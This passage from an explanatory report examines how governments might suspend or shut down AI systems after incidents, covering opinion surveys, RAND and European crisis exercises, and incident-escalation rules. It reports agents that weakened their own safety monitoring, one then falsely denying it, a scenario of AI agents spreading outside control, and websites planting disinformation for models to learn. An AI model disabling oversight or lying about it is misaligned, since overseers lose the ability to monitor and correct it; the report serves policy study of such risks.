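| Public Citizen and others | A lawsuit to block further development | None | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises on testing and alerts | None | None |

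The two withdrawals that governments ordered in 2026 were of Claude and of Waymo's freeway rides. Both relied on existing powers, and neither followed a disaster. Creating new powers takes longer, and five months after the Medicare breach Australia had not yet introduced a bill.

### What people say after hearing about an AI failure

Experiments suggest that bad news about AI increases support for stopping it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than others to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even without that information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a stop. As in the opinion polls, though, no one was asked to give up an AI system they already used.

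Their reaction to a real disaster may also depend on whose account of it they believe. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a national survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government tended to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies and their technology were less willing to restrict it. After an ambiguous accident, the two groups might believe different accounts of what happened.

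A survey that began before the accident would give better evidence. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes one that has questioned 11 American adults every day since April 2024, so that researchers can compare opinion before and after an incident. But a week of answers comes from only 77 people, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Only a very large shift would show up in the first week, when officials handling an emergency would most want to know about it.

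### Officials rehearse an AI crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might behave in a crisis caused by AI. For *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), it ran the same two-hour exercise four times with 50 people in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

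In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down systems that might be infected. They also thought the government was poorly equipped to do so, and had no plan for finding the systems and switching them off. They weren't sure what else a shutdown would damage.

Uncertainty about the cause was just as serious a problem. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war, but if the AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to contain it. They could not prepare for both at once, although some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

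The exercise is a weak test of a protective coalition because the players had no customers or investors to answer to. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France each dealt with a fictional crisis in which criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and their own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

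Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had made a mistake and accepting the political and economic damage of opposing a national champion. The officials also relied on the developer to tell them how dangerous the model was. They had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. Then a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring the first developer.

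In both exercises, senior people were short of plans and independent knowledge, even though nobody was lobbying them. The exercises don't predict what a real cabinet would do, and Girven describes the goal of RAND's wider series as preparedness, not prediction.

### If the first warning is small

A misaligned system may never cause an obvious disaster while it can still be stopped, and its first visible harm could look like an ordinary fault. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation for it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

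Even the existence of an incident can be unclear. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its rules for raising the alarm against ten incidents, including one with no single triggering event and another in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a third, a network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors discovered the network, which monitoring of the AI systems had missed.

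Small incidents may justify a withdrawal only if somebody considers them together. Suppose an official thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, and would switch it off above 15 percent. An agent running on the model then breaks into a server, which is three times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it isn't. The chance rises to about 14 percent, so the model stays on. A second, unrelated incident of the same kind would raise it to about 32 percent. But if a different agency handles each incident and starts again from 5 percent, neither agency's estimate reaches 15 percent, and the model stays on.

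A government could avoid this by keeping one register of incidents and deciding in advance how many would trigger a temporary suspension. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' work also wanted thresholds agreed beforehand. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that the response should still work when detection and verification are going badly. That favours measures officials can take before they are sure of the cause, such as a short suspension with an older model as a fallback.

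Suspending a model over a few minor incidents would be politically difficult, because few voters would be frightened by the incidents and every customer would notice the suspension. A shutdown after something worse would have more support, but it might come too late to fix anything. By the second half of RAND's American exercise, hardly anyone would have objected to switching the agents off, but many of the players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.
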